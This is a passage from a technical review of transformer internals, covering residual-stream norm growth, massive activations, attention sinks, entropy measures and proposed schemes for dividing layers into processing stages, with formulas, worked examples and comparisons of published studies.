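A layer can learn larger weights to compensate for a longer stream, but *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* notes that this works only on average across tokens. Suppose a layer has learned to write vectors of length 10 into streams that are typically 100 long, an update of 10 per cent. If it adds the same vector to a token whose stream is 300 long, the update is only about 3 per cent.

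*The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes the stream's length in pre-norm models as "close to free in the forward direction", but says it matters in the backward direction, where training computes the gradients it uses to adjust the weights. The derivative of $\mathrm{Norm}(x)$ is proportional to $1/\lVert x \rVert$, so doubling the stream's length halves the gradient that flows back through the sublayer.

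### Do models overshadow what they can't delete?

Csordás and colleagues point out that before training, every sublayer receives normalised input and produces outputs of the same expected length, so the residual stream's norm grows with depth simply because these outputs accumulate. Kim and colleagues, comparing normalisation schemes, found that the variance of the stream in a pre-norm model with 1.5 billion parameters rose linearly with depth at initialisation, which corresponds to square-root growth in the norm. As training went on, the variance came to rise exponentially with depth. Accumulation alone does not explain why training makes later layers add longer vectors to the stream.

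Heimersheim and Turner considered two explanations for why later layers in GPT-2 XL produce longer outputs. Later layers could have larger weights, or the stream could have some property that lengthens the outputs and that normalisation doesn't remove, such as the number of features it contains. They found evidence for larger weights. The matrices through which attention heads write to the stream grew with depth at about the same rate as the attention outputs. When they fed random vectors of the same size into each MLP, the outputs grew at about 4.5 per cent per layer between layers 30 and 43, so this growth must come from the layers themselves. Earlier measurements that they cite also show growth in the weights that write to the stream but not in those that read from it.

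It is still partly unclear why the norms grow with depth. Compared with real inputs, random inputs produced attention outputs with about five times the norm and activated about four times as many MLP neurons. None of the individual MLP weight matrices grew at the expected rate, but the share of active neurons rose from layer 5 to about layer 20.

Their tentative explanation for why a model would learn this growth is that deleting old features is harder than writing new ones at a greater length and letting the old ones shrink in proportion. To remove a feature $v$ from the stream, a layer has to write exactly $-v$. But a feature of length 10 in a stream of length 100 looks the same after normalisation as a feature of length 20 in a stream of length 200, so a layer that writes a cancelling vector of length 10 in both cases deletes the first feature but only half of the second. At 4.5 per cent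 growth per layer, an old feature's share of the stream halves about every 16 layers.

Readers objected that the post explained better how the norm grows than why it does, and the authors agreed that they had only a guess about why. One commenter proposed instead that longer vectors let layers choose among a larger number of nearly perpendicular directions. The commenter suggested testing this by changing the number of attention heads, but conceded that this would also change the model's loss (its prediction error). The authors also acknowledged that, if old features fade, a model needs some way to amplify any it will use much later.

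The falling norms in some EleutherAI models are a more serious problem for the explanation, because they show that later layers can cancel part of the stream. Heimersheim and Turner suggest that a model may learn to predict the stream's length well enough to do this. They use the same idea to explain the curve at position 0, where the norm rises sharply early and falls near the end. The token there can't attend to any others, so its stream is the same for every prompt and its length is easy to predict. This addition lets the explanation cover more cases but makes it harder to refute, because it now allows both rising and falling norms.

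Weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, should limit how much the outputs of later layers grow. Csordás and colleagues give this as a reason why those outputs don't grow fully in proportion to the residual stream. But developers often exempt the gains in the normalisation layers from weight decay, as Heimersheim and Turner noted in a later correction, and a model can then increase a layer's output by raising those gains without incurring the penalty. Exponential growth is therefore weaker evidence of a useful function than it would be if the penalty applied to the gains.

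### The effective layer horizon

If growth makes old contributions fade, late layers should make little use of what early layers added. Suppose the residual stream has norm 100 and the first MLP adds a vector of norm 5. If the stream's norm grows by 5 per cent per layer, it reaches 432 after 30 layers, and the vector's norm is then about 1.2 per cent of the stream's, down from 5 per cent.

Turner proposed measuring this with the effective layer horizon, the smallest number $k$ such that restricting every layer to the outputs of the previous $k$ layers does not qualitatively change what the model does. Joseph Miller tested the idea by restricting the layers of GPT-2 XL in this way. The model's loss was almost 9 at the shortest horizons and approached the intact model's 3.14 as the horizon increased. Loss fell fastest between horizons of 10 and 25 layers. GPT-2 small, with only 12 layers, seemed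 too small to have such a horizon.

This fits the idea that old contributions matter less and less, but Turner's write-up acknowledges a confounder. With a horizon of 30, the first 30 layers still receive every earlier output, so only the last 18 of the 48 layers lose any input. The loss would therefore improve with a longer horizon even if every layer depended on its oldest inputs as much as its newest. The experiment also didn't vary how fast the norm grew, so late layers might depend little on early outputs for reasons other than norm growth.

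### Later models

The residual-stream norm of Llama 3.1 70B also grows rapidly. On ten grade-school mathematics problems, Csordás and colleagues found that the sublayer outputs grew more slowly than the stream. Their size relative to the stream stayed fairly steady through the first half of the network, dropped sharply around the middle, especially for attention, and rose again in the last few layers.

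They also measured the cosine between each update and the stream. They interpret a value near zero as writing a new feature, a negative value as erasing an existing one and a positive value as strengthening it. The cosine was mostly positive near the start, then largely negative for the rest of the first half. It turned positive again at about the depth where the relative size of the updates dropped. So Llama seems to erase a fair amount, contrary to a strict version of the claim that deletion is too hard. The norm can still grow while the cosine is negative, because an update 30 per cent as long as the stream shortens it only if the cosine is below −0.15.

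The cosine is a rough guide, as Csordás and colleagues acknowledge. If a layer erases one feature and writes another in the same update, the cosine reflects only the erasing. Models probably also store features in overlapping directions, so a new feature can have a non-zero cosine with the old ones. The drop at mid-depth isn't universal. Relative update size was more stable in the Qwen 3 models, and in the 32-billion-parameter version, early layers contributed less than late ones.

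In *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) measured the norm of the residual stream and the angle by which each layer turned it, using about two million tokens of web text. In Pythia-410m, which has 24 layers, the first and last layers turned the stream by close to 90 degrees and changed its norm a lot. The layers in between made small, similar turns and changed the norm little. This pattern held for 99.6 per cent of tokens, and the exceptions they checked were the first tokens of documents, whose streams stopped turning early. Results were similar in other Pythia models and in Qwen-2.5, but in OPT the last layer didn't turn the stream much on average.

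In deeper models, each middle layer turned the residual stream less, roughly in inverse proportion to depth, so doubling the number of layers about halved the turn at each one. The part of the loss that depends on depth also fell roughly in inverse proportion to depth. Liu and colleagues infer that most middle layers do similar work and reduce error by averaging, though they acknowledge that they can't rule out other mechanisms that would produce the same pattern.

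Liu and colleagues use 0.45 radians, or 26 degrees, as the typical angle by which a middle layer of Pythia-410m turns the residual vector. If each update were at right angles to the vector, the growth formula gives an 11 per cent increase in norm per layer, or a tenfold increase over 22 layers. If the norm instead stays roughly constant, each update must also remove about 10 per cent of the old vector. That would be consistent with the falling norms that Heimersheim and Turner saw in some EleutherAI models.

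The large changes at the two ends may have mundane causes. Embeddings can be very short. In the pre-norm model studied in *SiameseNorm* (2026), the stream started with a magnitude of about 2. Adding an update of length 10 at right angles to a vector of length 2 turns the vector by 79 degrees and makes it about five times as long, whatever the update contains. When *SiameseNorm* normalised the embedding to a magnitude of about 45, the early part of the norm profile flattened, but the model got slightly worse at predicting text (perplexity rose by 0.4), so the short start may be useful.

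Liu and colleagues took their vectors from the list of hidden states that the Hugging Face library returns. For Pythia, the last entry in that list comes after the final normalisation, so the jump they report at the last layer probably includes its effect. Normalisation may not explain the whole jump, since Csordás and colleagues found larger relative updates over the last few layers of Llama, not just at the final step.

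### Small updates are not idle layers

A layer can matter for the model's predictions even if its update is small relative to the residual stream. Csordás and colleagues skipped layers of Llama 3.1 70B one at a time and found that those in the second half affected next-token predictions about as much as those in the first half, despite their smaller relative updates.

Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, show how far accumulation alone makes layers look redundant. They compute a score from the similarity between the streams at every pair of layers. For a model with $L$ layers, it runs from 1, if all the layers' streams are equivalent, to $L$, if they are all unrelated. Even if every layer adds something entirely unrelated to what the others add, the score is only

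$$\frac{2L}{L+1}$$

which is always below 2, because each stream contains everything that earlier layers wrote. For 32 layers, it is 1.94. Llama 3.1 8B scored about 1.5, and a copy with random weights, which can't have learned to use or neglect any layer, scored about 1.1. A low score therefore isn't evidence that a model wastes its depth.

Fifteen of the sixteen models scored below the reference value. Gahtan and colleagues trace most of the shortfall to correlation between the layers' updates. Liu and colleagues found only weak correlation between neighbouring updates, but both findings can be true because the two teams used different measures. Liu and colleagues measured the angle between two updates to the same token. Gahtan and colleagues used a similarity score that compares the relative positions that two layers give to a set of inputs, and ignores rotation. If one layer's updates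 are a rotated copy of another's, they can be at right angles for every token and still get a perfect similarity score.

### How other designs change the curve

A design that normalises the stream itself, or what enters it, changes the norm profile without necessarily changing what the model computes from a text. Kim and colleagues compared the three main placements in models with 1.5 billion parameters, using 1,000 samples of Wikipedia text. In the post-norm model, the variance stayed roughly constant with depth throughout training. In the pre-norm model, it became exponential. The peri-norm model, which also normalises each sublayer's output, was in between. If that output has a constant variance $\beta$ and is uncorrelated with the stream, then

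$$\mathrm{Var}(x^{\ell+1}) \approx \mathrm{Var}(x^{\ell}) + \beta$$

and the norm grows with the square root of depth. The output normalisation has learned gains, however, and these changed with depth during training, so a peri-norm model can still learn to write longer vectors in later layers.

*SiameseNorm* explains that post-norm gives each block more influence by keeping the stream's scale fixed, but that repeated normalisation on the main path can make gradients vanish or explode in deep networks. Developers have therefore looked for ways to limit the stream's growth while keeping the direct path for gradients. *LayerRoPE* (2026) describes one such method, LayerNorm Scaling, which multiplies the normalised input to each block by $1/\sqrt{\ell+1}$, so that deeper blocks receive smaller inputs. If each block's output shrinks in proportion to its input and is at right angles to the stream,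 the squared norm grows only with the logarithm of depth.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) takes a different approach and rescales the stream itself. After $n$ sublayers with outputs $h_1, \ldots, h_n$, the stream is

$$x_n = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}} \sum_{t=1}^{n} h_t = \sqrt{\frac{n-1}{n}}\; x_{n-1} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\, h_n$$

If all the outputs have the same RMS and are orthogonal to one another, the stream's RMS stays constant. Each step scales the old stream down slightly as it adds the new output, so every sublayer contributes equally. If the outputs point partly in the same direction as the existing stream, as they do in GPT-2 XL, the norm still rises, because dividing by $\sqrt{n}$ removes only the growth that comes from adding orthogonal vectors.

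## How one high-norm token shapes both measurements

In most trained language models, a few tokens have residual-stream norms far above the rest, and many attention heads put most of their weight on those tokens. Often the only such token is the first in the input, which in many models is a beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token. When its norm jumps at some layer, the average norm rises, and attention entropy and matrix-based entropy fall. All three measures can therefore change at the same layer because of one token that carries almost no information about the text.

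### From a massive activation to an attention sink

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) examined the individual entries that make these vectors so long in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*. In LLaMA2-13B, two entries of the first token's vector averaged about −1,278 and −788, while the median entry had a magnitude of about 0.4. They loosely define a massive activation as an entry whose magnitude is above 100 and at least around 1,000 times the median. The two entries alone give the vector a norm of about 1,500. If all 5,120 entries had the median magnitude, the norm would be about 29.

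Massive activations appear abruptly. In LLaMA2-7B, they first appear in the output of layer 2 and stay nearly constant until layer 30, so they can't come from the gradual accumulation that increases the norms of ordinary tokens. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues traced them to the MLPs in Pythia 410M. The tokens that have them vary by model. Sun and colleagues found them only on the first token in GPT-2 and LLaMA2-13B, but also on the first full stop or newline in LLaMA2-7B. In Mistral-7B and LLaMA2-70B, they also occurred on other delimiters and on words with little meaning of their own, such as "and" and "of".

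Before the next attention layer, normalisation divides the LLaMA2-13B vector by its RMS of about 21. The two large entries become roughly −61 and −38, and an entry of 0.4 becomes 0.02. The normalised vector is therefore almost the same whatever the first token is, and so are the key and value each head computes from it.

Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, measured those keys and values in Llama 3 8B. The first token's stream was far longer than the other tokens' streams from about the second block onwards, but its keys and values were much shorter than average. Its attention scores were high anyway, because a score also depends on the angle between query and key:

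$$q_i \cdot k_j = \lVert q_i \rVert \, \lVert k_j \rVert \cos(q_i, k_j)$$

A key half as long as the others gets four times their score if its cosine with the query is 0.8 and theirs is 0.1. In Llama 3 8B, the first token's key had a much higher cosine with the other tokens' queries than ordinary keys did.

The softmax then turns this advantage into most of the attention weight. The weights must also sum to one, so a head still has to put its weight somewhere when no token is relevant. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023) introduced the name "attention sink" for the tokens that receive this weight. The sink's value vector is short, so the head adds very little to the stream. Its low attention entropy therefore reflects inactivity rather than selective attention to one useful word.

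Sun and colleagues tested whether massive activations carry information about the text. When they set the massive activations in LLaMA2-7B to zero, only at the layer where they first appear, average accuracy on five question-answering and common-sense benchmarks fell from 68.95 to 36.75 per cent, and perplexity became infinite. Zeroing the same number of median-sized entries did no harm. Replacing the massive activations with their averages over 100 sequences left accuracy at 68.94 per cent, so the model depends on these activations but does not need them to vary with the input.

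Researchers disagree somewhat about what the sink contributes. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) describes it as a constant bias that attention adds to the stream, while Gu and colleagues emphasise that it stores surplus attention without contributing to the output. The two descriptions differ mainly in how close to zero the sink's value vector is. In both, the head copies nearly the same content from the sink whatever the prompt, although the weight it places on the sink can vary.

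### Measuring the sink

Gu and colleagues average the weight that a head places on the first token over all $T$ query tokens, and count the head as having a sink if the average exceeds a threshold, usually 0.3. The sink rate is the share of heads that qualify:

$$\bar{A}^{(h)} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} A^{(h)}_{i1}, \qquad \text{sink rate} = \frac{\#\{h : \bar{A}^{(h)} > 0.3\}}{\text{number of heads}}$$

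The sink rate tends to fall as the text gets longer, so comparisons between models use a fixed length, such as 64 tokens. On natural text of that length, the rate was 99 per cent in Llama 3 8B and 77 per cent in GPT-2 XL. It was still high on random sequences of tokens, at 91 and 70 per cent. The subject of the text made almost no difference across the 17 domains of the Pile, a large training corpus.

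Sinks develop during training. In small Llama-style models that Gu and colleagues trained, sinks appeared between steps 1,000 and 2,000. The final sink rate also depended on settings unrelated to any task. It rose from 15 to 41 per cent as they increased weight decay from 0 to 0.5, although loss got slightly worse.

When Gu and colleagues repeated a single token throughout the input, the sink rate fell to zero in the Llama and Mistral models. These models encode position only inside the attention scores, so the repeated tokens have identical residual streams at every layer. They all have the massive activation, and attention spreads across them. GPT-2 XL adds a position vector to each embedding, which keeps the tokens distinct, and its sink rate stayed at 62 per cent.

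In the repeated-token case, attention entropy is higher than with a sink because attention is spread out, but matrix-based entropy is zero because all the token vectors are identical. The two measures usually rise and fall together.

### Why one long vector lowers matrix-based entropy

Because matrix-based entropy depends on squared lengths, one very long vector can pull it towards zero. Theorem 1 of Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues makes this exact. Let $M$ be the squared norm of the first token and $R$ the sum of the squared norms of all the others. Let $\theta_i$ be the angle between token $i$ and the first token, and define their alignment as

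$$\alpha = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{i>1} \lVert x_i \rVert^2 \cos^2\theta_i$$

Alignment is 0 if all the other tokens are at right angles to the first, and 1 if they all lie along its line. The theorem states that the largest singular value $\sigma_1$ of the token matrix satisfies

$$\sigma_1^2 \ge M + \alpha R$$

The square of the largest singular value is the maximum squared length, summed over all tokens, that a single direction can capture. The direction of the first token captures all of that token's squared length, $M$, plus $\lVert x_i \rVert^2\cos^2\theta_i$ from every other token, for a total of $M + \alpha R$. The square of the largest singular value is therefore at least $M + \alpha R$.

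Dividing by the total squared length, $M + R$, gives a minimum share for the leading direction, and that share limits the entropy:

$$p = \frac{M + \alpha R}{M + R}, \qquad H(X) \le -p\log p - (1-p)\log(1-p) + (1-p)\log(r-1)$$

Here $r$ is the number of independent directions, which is at most the number of tokens. The bound is reached in the most spread-out case, when the remaining $1-p$ is divided evenly among the other $r-1$ directions. This bound has the same form as the entropy of a head with a strong sink, with $p$ in place of the weight on the sink.

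Suppose a prompt has 100 tokens, the BOS token has norm 1,000, and the others have norm 10 and are at right angles to it. Then $M$ is 1,000,000 and $R$ is 9,900, so the BOS token's direction accounts for 99.0 per cent of the total squared norm. Matrix-based entropy is at most 0.10 nats, out of a possible 4.61. The table varies the prompt length and the BOS token's norm, and assumes the other tokens remain at right angles to the BOS token.

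| Tokens | BOS norm | Other norms | Share of the BOS direction | Highest possible entropy | Maximum for any prompt of this length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 10 | 99.0% | 0.10 | 4.61 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 90.9% | 0.93 | 6.91 |
| 100 | 100 | 10 | 50.3% | 2.98 | 4.61 |
| 100 | 10 | 10 | 1.0% | 4.61 | 4.61 |

In the 100-token prompt with a BOS norm of 1,000, the other 99 tokens have almost no effect on the entropy. It is 0.100 nats if they are all at right angles to one another and 0.055 if they all lie along a single line. Without the BOS token, the same two arrangements would give 4.60 and 0.

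The same BOS norm lowers entropy less in a longer prompt, because more tokens contribute to $R$. Dividing by the logarithm of the number of tokens doesn't remove this effect. Normalised entropy is 0.02 for 100 tokens and 0.13 for 1,000, even though the vector norms are the same. Someone comparing short and long prompts could easily mistake this difference for the model compressing short texts more.

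The average norm has the same problem. In the 100-token prompt, it is 19.9 with the BOS token and 10 without it, so one token nearly doubles the average. The median is 10 either way.

### Correlations and an ablation

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues ran about 7,500 grade-school math problems from the GSM8K dataset through six models with 410 million to 8 billion parameters. For each model, they calculated how much the BOS norm, matrix-based entropy and sink rate changed from one layer to the next. Changes in BOS norm had an average correlation of −0.9 with changes in matrix-based entropy in the same layer. Their correlation with changes in sink rate one layer later was 0.58. The delay makes sense because a long vector can affect attention only in layers after the one that writes it.

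The average correlation includes Llama 3 8B, where the BOS norm was very large in almost every layer, leaving little change between layers to correlate. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues call the correlation for this model ill-defined, and say that it weakens the average and increases the spread across models. In the models with a clear jump, a few layers probably account for most of the correlation. The correlation is good evidence that the curves jump in the same place, but much weaker evidence that they move together elsewhere.

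The theorem supplies the missing evidence for matrix-based entropy. In Pythia 410M, the upper bound almost coincided with the measured entropy in the layers where the BOS norm dominated. Alignment contributed little, so the length of the BOS vector is enough to explain the drop. The theorem does not cover attention, so evidence for a link to attention sinks has to come from experiments.

Llama 3 8B provides the clearest one. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed the first layer's MLP output to the BOS token and left the rest of the model unchanged. The BOS norm then stayed within twice that of the other tokens, and the sink rate fell from 0.85–1.0 to 0 at every depth. Matrix-based entropy stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 instead of dropping to 0.02. (The paper's text gives these values in bits, but its caption for the same six-model measure calls it normalised entropy.)

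In two other models, Pythia 410M and Qwen2 7B, massive activations build up in more than one stage. Removing one stage only partly reduced the compression, but removing all of them eliminated it. In some cases, sinks persisted even though matrix-based entropy had recovered.

That exception is less surprising given that the two effects depend on different properties of the BOS vector. If a researcher divided the BOS vector by 100 just after the massive activation formed, matrix-based entropy at that layer would rise immediately, but normalisation would leave the next layer's attention weights practically unchanged, so the sink would remain. The token is a sink because of its direction, which the few huge entries determine. Removing the MLP output changes both the length and the direction, so the ablation can't show which of them a given effect depends on.

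In the ablation, the sinks may have vanished from a model that could no longer process text normally, because some models stop working when they lose their massive activations, as Sun and colleagues' experiment shows. The ablation still shows that the MLP output causes both effects, but it gives little idea of how a working model without that output would distribute its attention.

The gap between the BOS norm and the other tokens' norms can also open without a jump in the BOS norm. In Gemma 7B, all tokens start with high norms, and the gap opens because the other tokens' norms shrink. A plot of the BOS norm alone would not show this. In the final layers of most models, the gap narrows mainly because the other tokens' norms grow, and the ratio falls from over 1,000 to under 10. As the third row of the table shows, matrix-based entropy can then recover substantially even if none of the other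 tokens changes direction.

### Compression as filtering

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues call the fall in matrix-based entropy in the middle layers the compression valley. Skean and colleagues had earlier explained it differently. They compared Pythia with BERT and with Mamba, which processes text without attention. Pythia had a pronounced valley, while entropy stayed high in BERT and changed less with depth in Mamba. The valley deepened as Pythia models grew from 14 million to 1 billion parameters, and as training progressed. Among five image transformers, only AIM, which predicts an image one patch at a time, showed a similar valley.

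Skean and colleagues inferred that models trained to predict the next item filter out non-local detail in their middle layers, but left the cause to future research.

Their own measurements inside each block favour the explanation based on a single long vector. Entropy dropped markedly after each addition to the residual stream, but the normalised inputs and the raw outputs of attention and the MLP often showed only mild compression. If the middle layers had removed most of the differences between tokens, the normalised inputs should be strongly compressed too, since normalisation mostly rescales each token's vector. But if the low entropy comes from one very long vector, normalisation raises the entropy by giving every token's vector a similar length.

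The middle layers also produced the best text embeddings, with the best intermediate layer beating the final one by 2 to 16 per cent on average across 32 tasks. This makes sense if the vectors of tokens other than the high-norm one remain as varied as before, but would be puzzling if the middle layers had discarded most of the content.

The comparison between training objectives may still be right. Sun and colleagues suggest that models store constants on the first token because it is the only token visible from every position in left-to-right prediction, so training to predict the next token could encourage massive activations, which lower the entropy. Sun and colleagues also found massive activations in image transformers, though less often and on varying patches, so left-to-right training can't be required. The filtering claim needs a direct test, and a simple one would be to recompute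 the entropy with the first token left out of the matrix. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues describe the middle layers as compressing information, but their theorem doesn't show that the other tokens lose any.

The same doubt applies to reasoning models. Skean and colleagues found higher matrix-based entropy in Qwen 2.5-Math, which had extra training on mathematics and step-by-step solutions, than in the ordinary Qwen 2.5. They interpret this as the model preserving more context, but a smaller gap between the first token's norm and the others' would also raise the entropy.

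### Models that need the sink less

If heads use the sink to avoid adding anything to the stream, giving them another way to do so should make the sink unnecessary. Gated attention multiplies each head's output by a gate between 0 and 1 that the layer computes from its input, so the output can be close to zero whatever the head's attention weights are. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) reports no attention sink in models trained this way on 3.5 trillion tokens.

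A value residual changes the sink from the other side, by adding each token's value vector from the first layer to its value vectors in later layers. In *Value Residual Learning* (2024), Zhou, Wu and colleagues found that this reduced the sink, the shrinking of the first token's values and the peak in its norm all at once. Their explanation is that small values and strong attention reinforce each other during training. The first layer's value vector for the first token isn't small, so adding it makes heavy attention to that token costly. (Their plots of "attention entropy" show the entropy of the average attention each token receives, and their text interprets high values as concentration, the reverse of what the formula gives.)

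*Attention Projection Mixing with Exogenous Anchors* (Su, 2026) compared both designs with a standard transformer at about 450 million parameters. The third column gives the number of principal components needed to explain 99 per cent of the variance in the hidden states, averaged over layers.

| Model | Average attention to the first token | Principal components | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.258 | 839 | 14.79 |
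| Gated attention | 0.009 | 880 | 14.64 |
| Value residual | 0.021 | 854 | 14.32 |

The gated model had no clear compression valley, and the value-residual model had a milder one than the standard model. Both predicted text slightly better than the standard model, so models don't need a strong sink or a deep valley to predict text well, at least at this size. However, the component count is a different measure from matrix-based entropy, so these results don't test the theorem's bound.

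A third approach changes the softmax itself. The GPT OSS models have a learned sink term $b$ in each head, which adds to the denominator:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\exp(b) + \sum_{t \le i}\exp(s_{it})}$$

The sink term lets the weights on real tokens sum to less than one, so a head doesn't need the BOS token to absorb surplus attention. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues still found BOS sinks and massive activations in these models. They suspect that the models still need the BOS token to store a constant, because the sink term has no value vector. This fits Sun and colleagues' finding that models trained with both an extra key and an extra value in attention don't develop massive activations. Sinks also didn't appear in models of up to 1 billion parameters when Gu and colleagues replaced the softmax with sigmoid weights that needn't sum to one.

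These designs complicate attention entropy. With a learned sink term, the usual formula no longer applies to the weights on real tokens alone, so a researcher has to rescale them or count the sink term as an extra token. The two choices can give very different values. GPT OSS also alternates layers that attend to the whole text with layers limited to nearby tokens. Heads in the limited layers often can't reach the BOS token, so the token's sink rate varies between layers purely because of the architecture.

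### Which averages should leave the sink out

An average norm meant to describe ordinary tokens should exclude sink tokens, with their norms plotted separately. The median is a reasonable alternative when there are only a few sink tokens. Matrix-based entropy is most informative when reported both with and without the sink tokens, since the difference shows how much of the compression comes from them.

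Attention entropy is different because the weight on the sink can vary with the input. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues compared web texts that produced strong and weak sinks, and found that the sinks differed mainly in the middle and late layers. Dropping the sink would discard this variation, which is another reason to report its weight separately from the entropy of the remaining weights. It also makes sense to exclude the first token when averaging over query tokens, because it can attend only to itself and so always has an entropy of zero.

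Delimiters and common words can also be sinks, so excluding position 0 isn't always enough. Identifying sink tokens by their norm in the model under study is safer. Measuring only the last token, as many studies do, doesn't avoid the problem either. In LLaMA2-7B, if a one-sentence prompt ends in its only full stop, that last token has a massive activation. If another sentence comes before it, the massive activation moves to the earlier full stop, and the norm at the last token drops sharply.

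## Dividing the network into processing stages

Researchers have proposed at least four ways to divide a transformer's layers into stages that do different kinds of work. Three are based largely on curves of attention entropy or vector norms. The fourth also uses experiments that delete, swap and repeat layers.

### Four schemes

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues call their scheme Mix-Compress-Refine. In the first 20 per cent of the network's depth, heads spread their attention broadly and tokens exchange information. The second phase, from 20 to 85 per cent, begins when the first token acquires its massive activation. Most heads then use that token as a sink and add little to the residual stream, while the model refines a representation that the researchers describe as compressed. Over the last 15 per cent, the norms of the other tokens catch up with the first token's, and heads shift to sharp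 positional patterns, in which each token attends to itself (identity heads) or to the token just before it (previous-token heads).

The massive activation defines the boundaries, so the percentages are only approximate. The mixing phase lasts a single layer in some models and about a fifth of the depth in others. In Llama 3 8B, the first of 32 layers produces the massive activation, while Pythia 410M makes the transition at layer 5 of 24.

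Their main evidence on attention is the mixing score, the average entropy over all query tokens, which falls from 0.70–0.75 to 0.3–0.4 after the first few layers. (The printed formula has no correction for length. But an uncorrected entropy of 0.7 nats corresponds to two effective tokens, which would hardly count as broad mixing, so the values are probably normalised.)

*Sparse Growing Transformer* reports a three-phase entropy curve in Qwen3-0.6B, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama 3.2 1B. It uses 100 examples from each of 11 benchmarks, which cover mathematics, code, general knowledge and questions about long documents. For each layer, it measures the length-normalised entropy of the last token's attention in each head and averages the results. The curve drops sharply in the shallow layers, rises gradually and then declines in the middle layers, and rises again in the deep layers before a final fall.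 The paper does not give layer numbers for the phases, and the curve has four turning points, so it could just as well be divided into five phases.

In Llama 8B and Mistral 7B, Zhou and colleagues found a pattern they call "concentration - dispersion - concentration". They give no boundaries either.

*The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Lee and colleagues, 2024) gives the most detailed scheme, with four stages, from a study of 16 models with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In detokenisation, early layers join pieces of words and names into single units. In feature engineering, the next layers build features such as the intended sense of a word. In prediction ensembling, which starts at about the midpoint, many neurons jointly turn those features into candidates for the next token. In residual sharpening, the final layers suppress unlikely candidates. Lad and colleagues describe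 the boundaries as approximate and say that several stages may occur within one layer.

| Scheme | Main measurement | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues | Entropy averaged over query tokens, and the first token's norm | Spread out | Concentrated on the first token | Concentrated on a token's own or a nearby position |
| *Sparse Growing Transformer* | Last token's entropy, normalised for length | Sharp fall | Rise, then fall | Rise, then fall |
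| Zhou and colleagues | Entropy of the attention that tokens receive | "Concentration" | "Dispersion" | "Concentration" |
| Lad and colleagues | Deleted and swapped layers, probes, logit lens | Attention to nearby tokens | Features, then predictions | Suppression of unlikely tokens |

### Where the curves conflict

The mixing score and the last-token entropy both fall sharply in the first few layers. After that, the schemes differ, in large part because they measure different things.

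Zhou and colleagues seem to contradict Mix-Compress-Refine at the start and in the middle. But their entropy is that of the attention each token receives, not the attention it gives. The two can differ completely, as four idealised heads on a 100-token text show (values in nats):

| Head | Entropy of attention given, averaged over tokens | Entropy of attention received |
|---|---|---|
| Even spread over all visible tokens | 3.64 | 4.20 |
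| All weight on the first token | 0 | 0 |
| Each token attends to itself | 0 | 4.61 |
| Each token attends to the previous one | 0 | 4.59 |

If heads shift their attention from the first token to each token's own position late in the network, as Mix-Compress-Refine claims, the mixing score would stay near zero while the entropy of attention received would climb to its maximum. Plots of the two measures would then have different slopes over the same layers, even though both were accurate. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues noticed that their score cannot separate sinks from identity or previous-token heads, so it doesn't show the boundary between their second and third phases. They had to find that boundary by comparing the weight on the first token with the weight on each token's own position.

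Zhou and colleagues add to the confusion by treating high entropy as concentrated attention, which is the reverse of its usual meaning. If they named the three phases by that rule, attention is actually spread out, then concentrated, then spread out again, which fits a sink in the middle layers. If their labels describe the attention correctly, the conflict in the early and middle layers is real. The first explanation seems more likely, because attention sinks are strong in the middle layers of other Llama models.

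Studies also disagree about the last layers. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that broad attention returned there only in Bloom 1.7B, the only model they compared that doesn't use rotary position embeddings (RoPE), which encode position by rotating queries and keys. They argue that RoPE makes sharp positional heads easier to form. But *Sparse Growing Transformer* reports a late rise in entropy in the three Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 models, which all use RoPE. A weaker sink could explain this rise. In the earlier 100-token example, reducing head A's weight on the first token from 0.9 to 0.8 raises its normalised entropy from 0.17 to 0.31, even though the remaining weight is still spread evenly over the other 99 tokens. Both studies include the first token when they calculate entropy, so neither can rule out this explanation. They also average over different tokens, and a pattern at the last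 position of a prompt may not hold at other positions.

Lad and colleagues measured how much attention goes to the previous 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 tokens. They found that attention is strongly biased towards nearby tokens in early layers and progressively less so in later ones. This is the opposite of Mix-Compress-Refine, in which attention is broad early and local late.

The conflict over the early layers is partly a matter of terminology. A head that spreads its weight evenly over the nearest 16 of 100 tokens is local, but it also counts as mixing because its normalised entropy is 0.60, well above the level of the middle layers. The sink can also account for some of the trend with depth. If a head puts 80 per cent of its weight on a distant first token, at most 20 per cent can go to nearby tokens, however local the rest of its attention is. Late positional heads should still increase the local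 share, but an average over all the heads in a layer could hide this increase if most heads still attend mainly to the sink.

### What a stage claim needs

A single long vector in the residual stream can bend the curves for norms, attention entropy and matrix-based entropy at about the same layer, so all three bends may have one trivial cause. To show that a boundary separates two kinds of processing, researchers need evidence that the layers on each side function differently. For example, removing, swapping or repeating layers might affect the model's behaviour differently on each side, or researchers might be able to decode something from the residual stream after the boundary that they couldn't decode before it.

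Lad and colleagues come closest to meeting this standard. They tested four GPT-2 and four Pythia models, without retraining, after deleting a single layer or swapping two neighbouring layers. The models typically kept 72 to 95 per cent of their original top-choice accuracy. Deleting the first layer or swapping it with the second ruined the predictions of every model and left output entropy very high. Swapping the last two layers did similar damage in some models, although the GPT-2 models largely kept their predictions.

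This is good evidence that the two ends of the network differ from the middle, but much weaker evidence that each stage does its proposed job. The embedding has a small norm, so the first layer's output determines much of the stream that later layers receive. In Pythia 410M, the first layer's MLP also contributes to the massive activation. Deleting the first layer could therefore break the model for reasons unrelated to joining word pieces.

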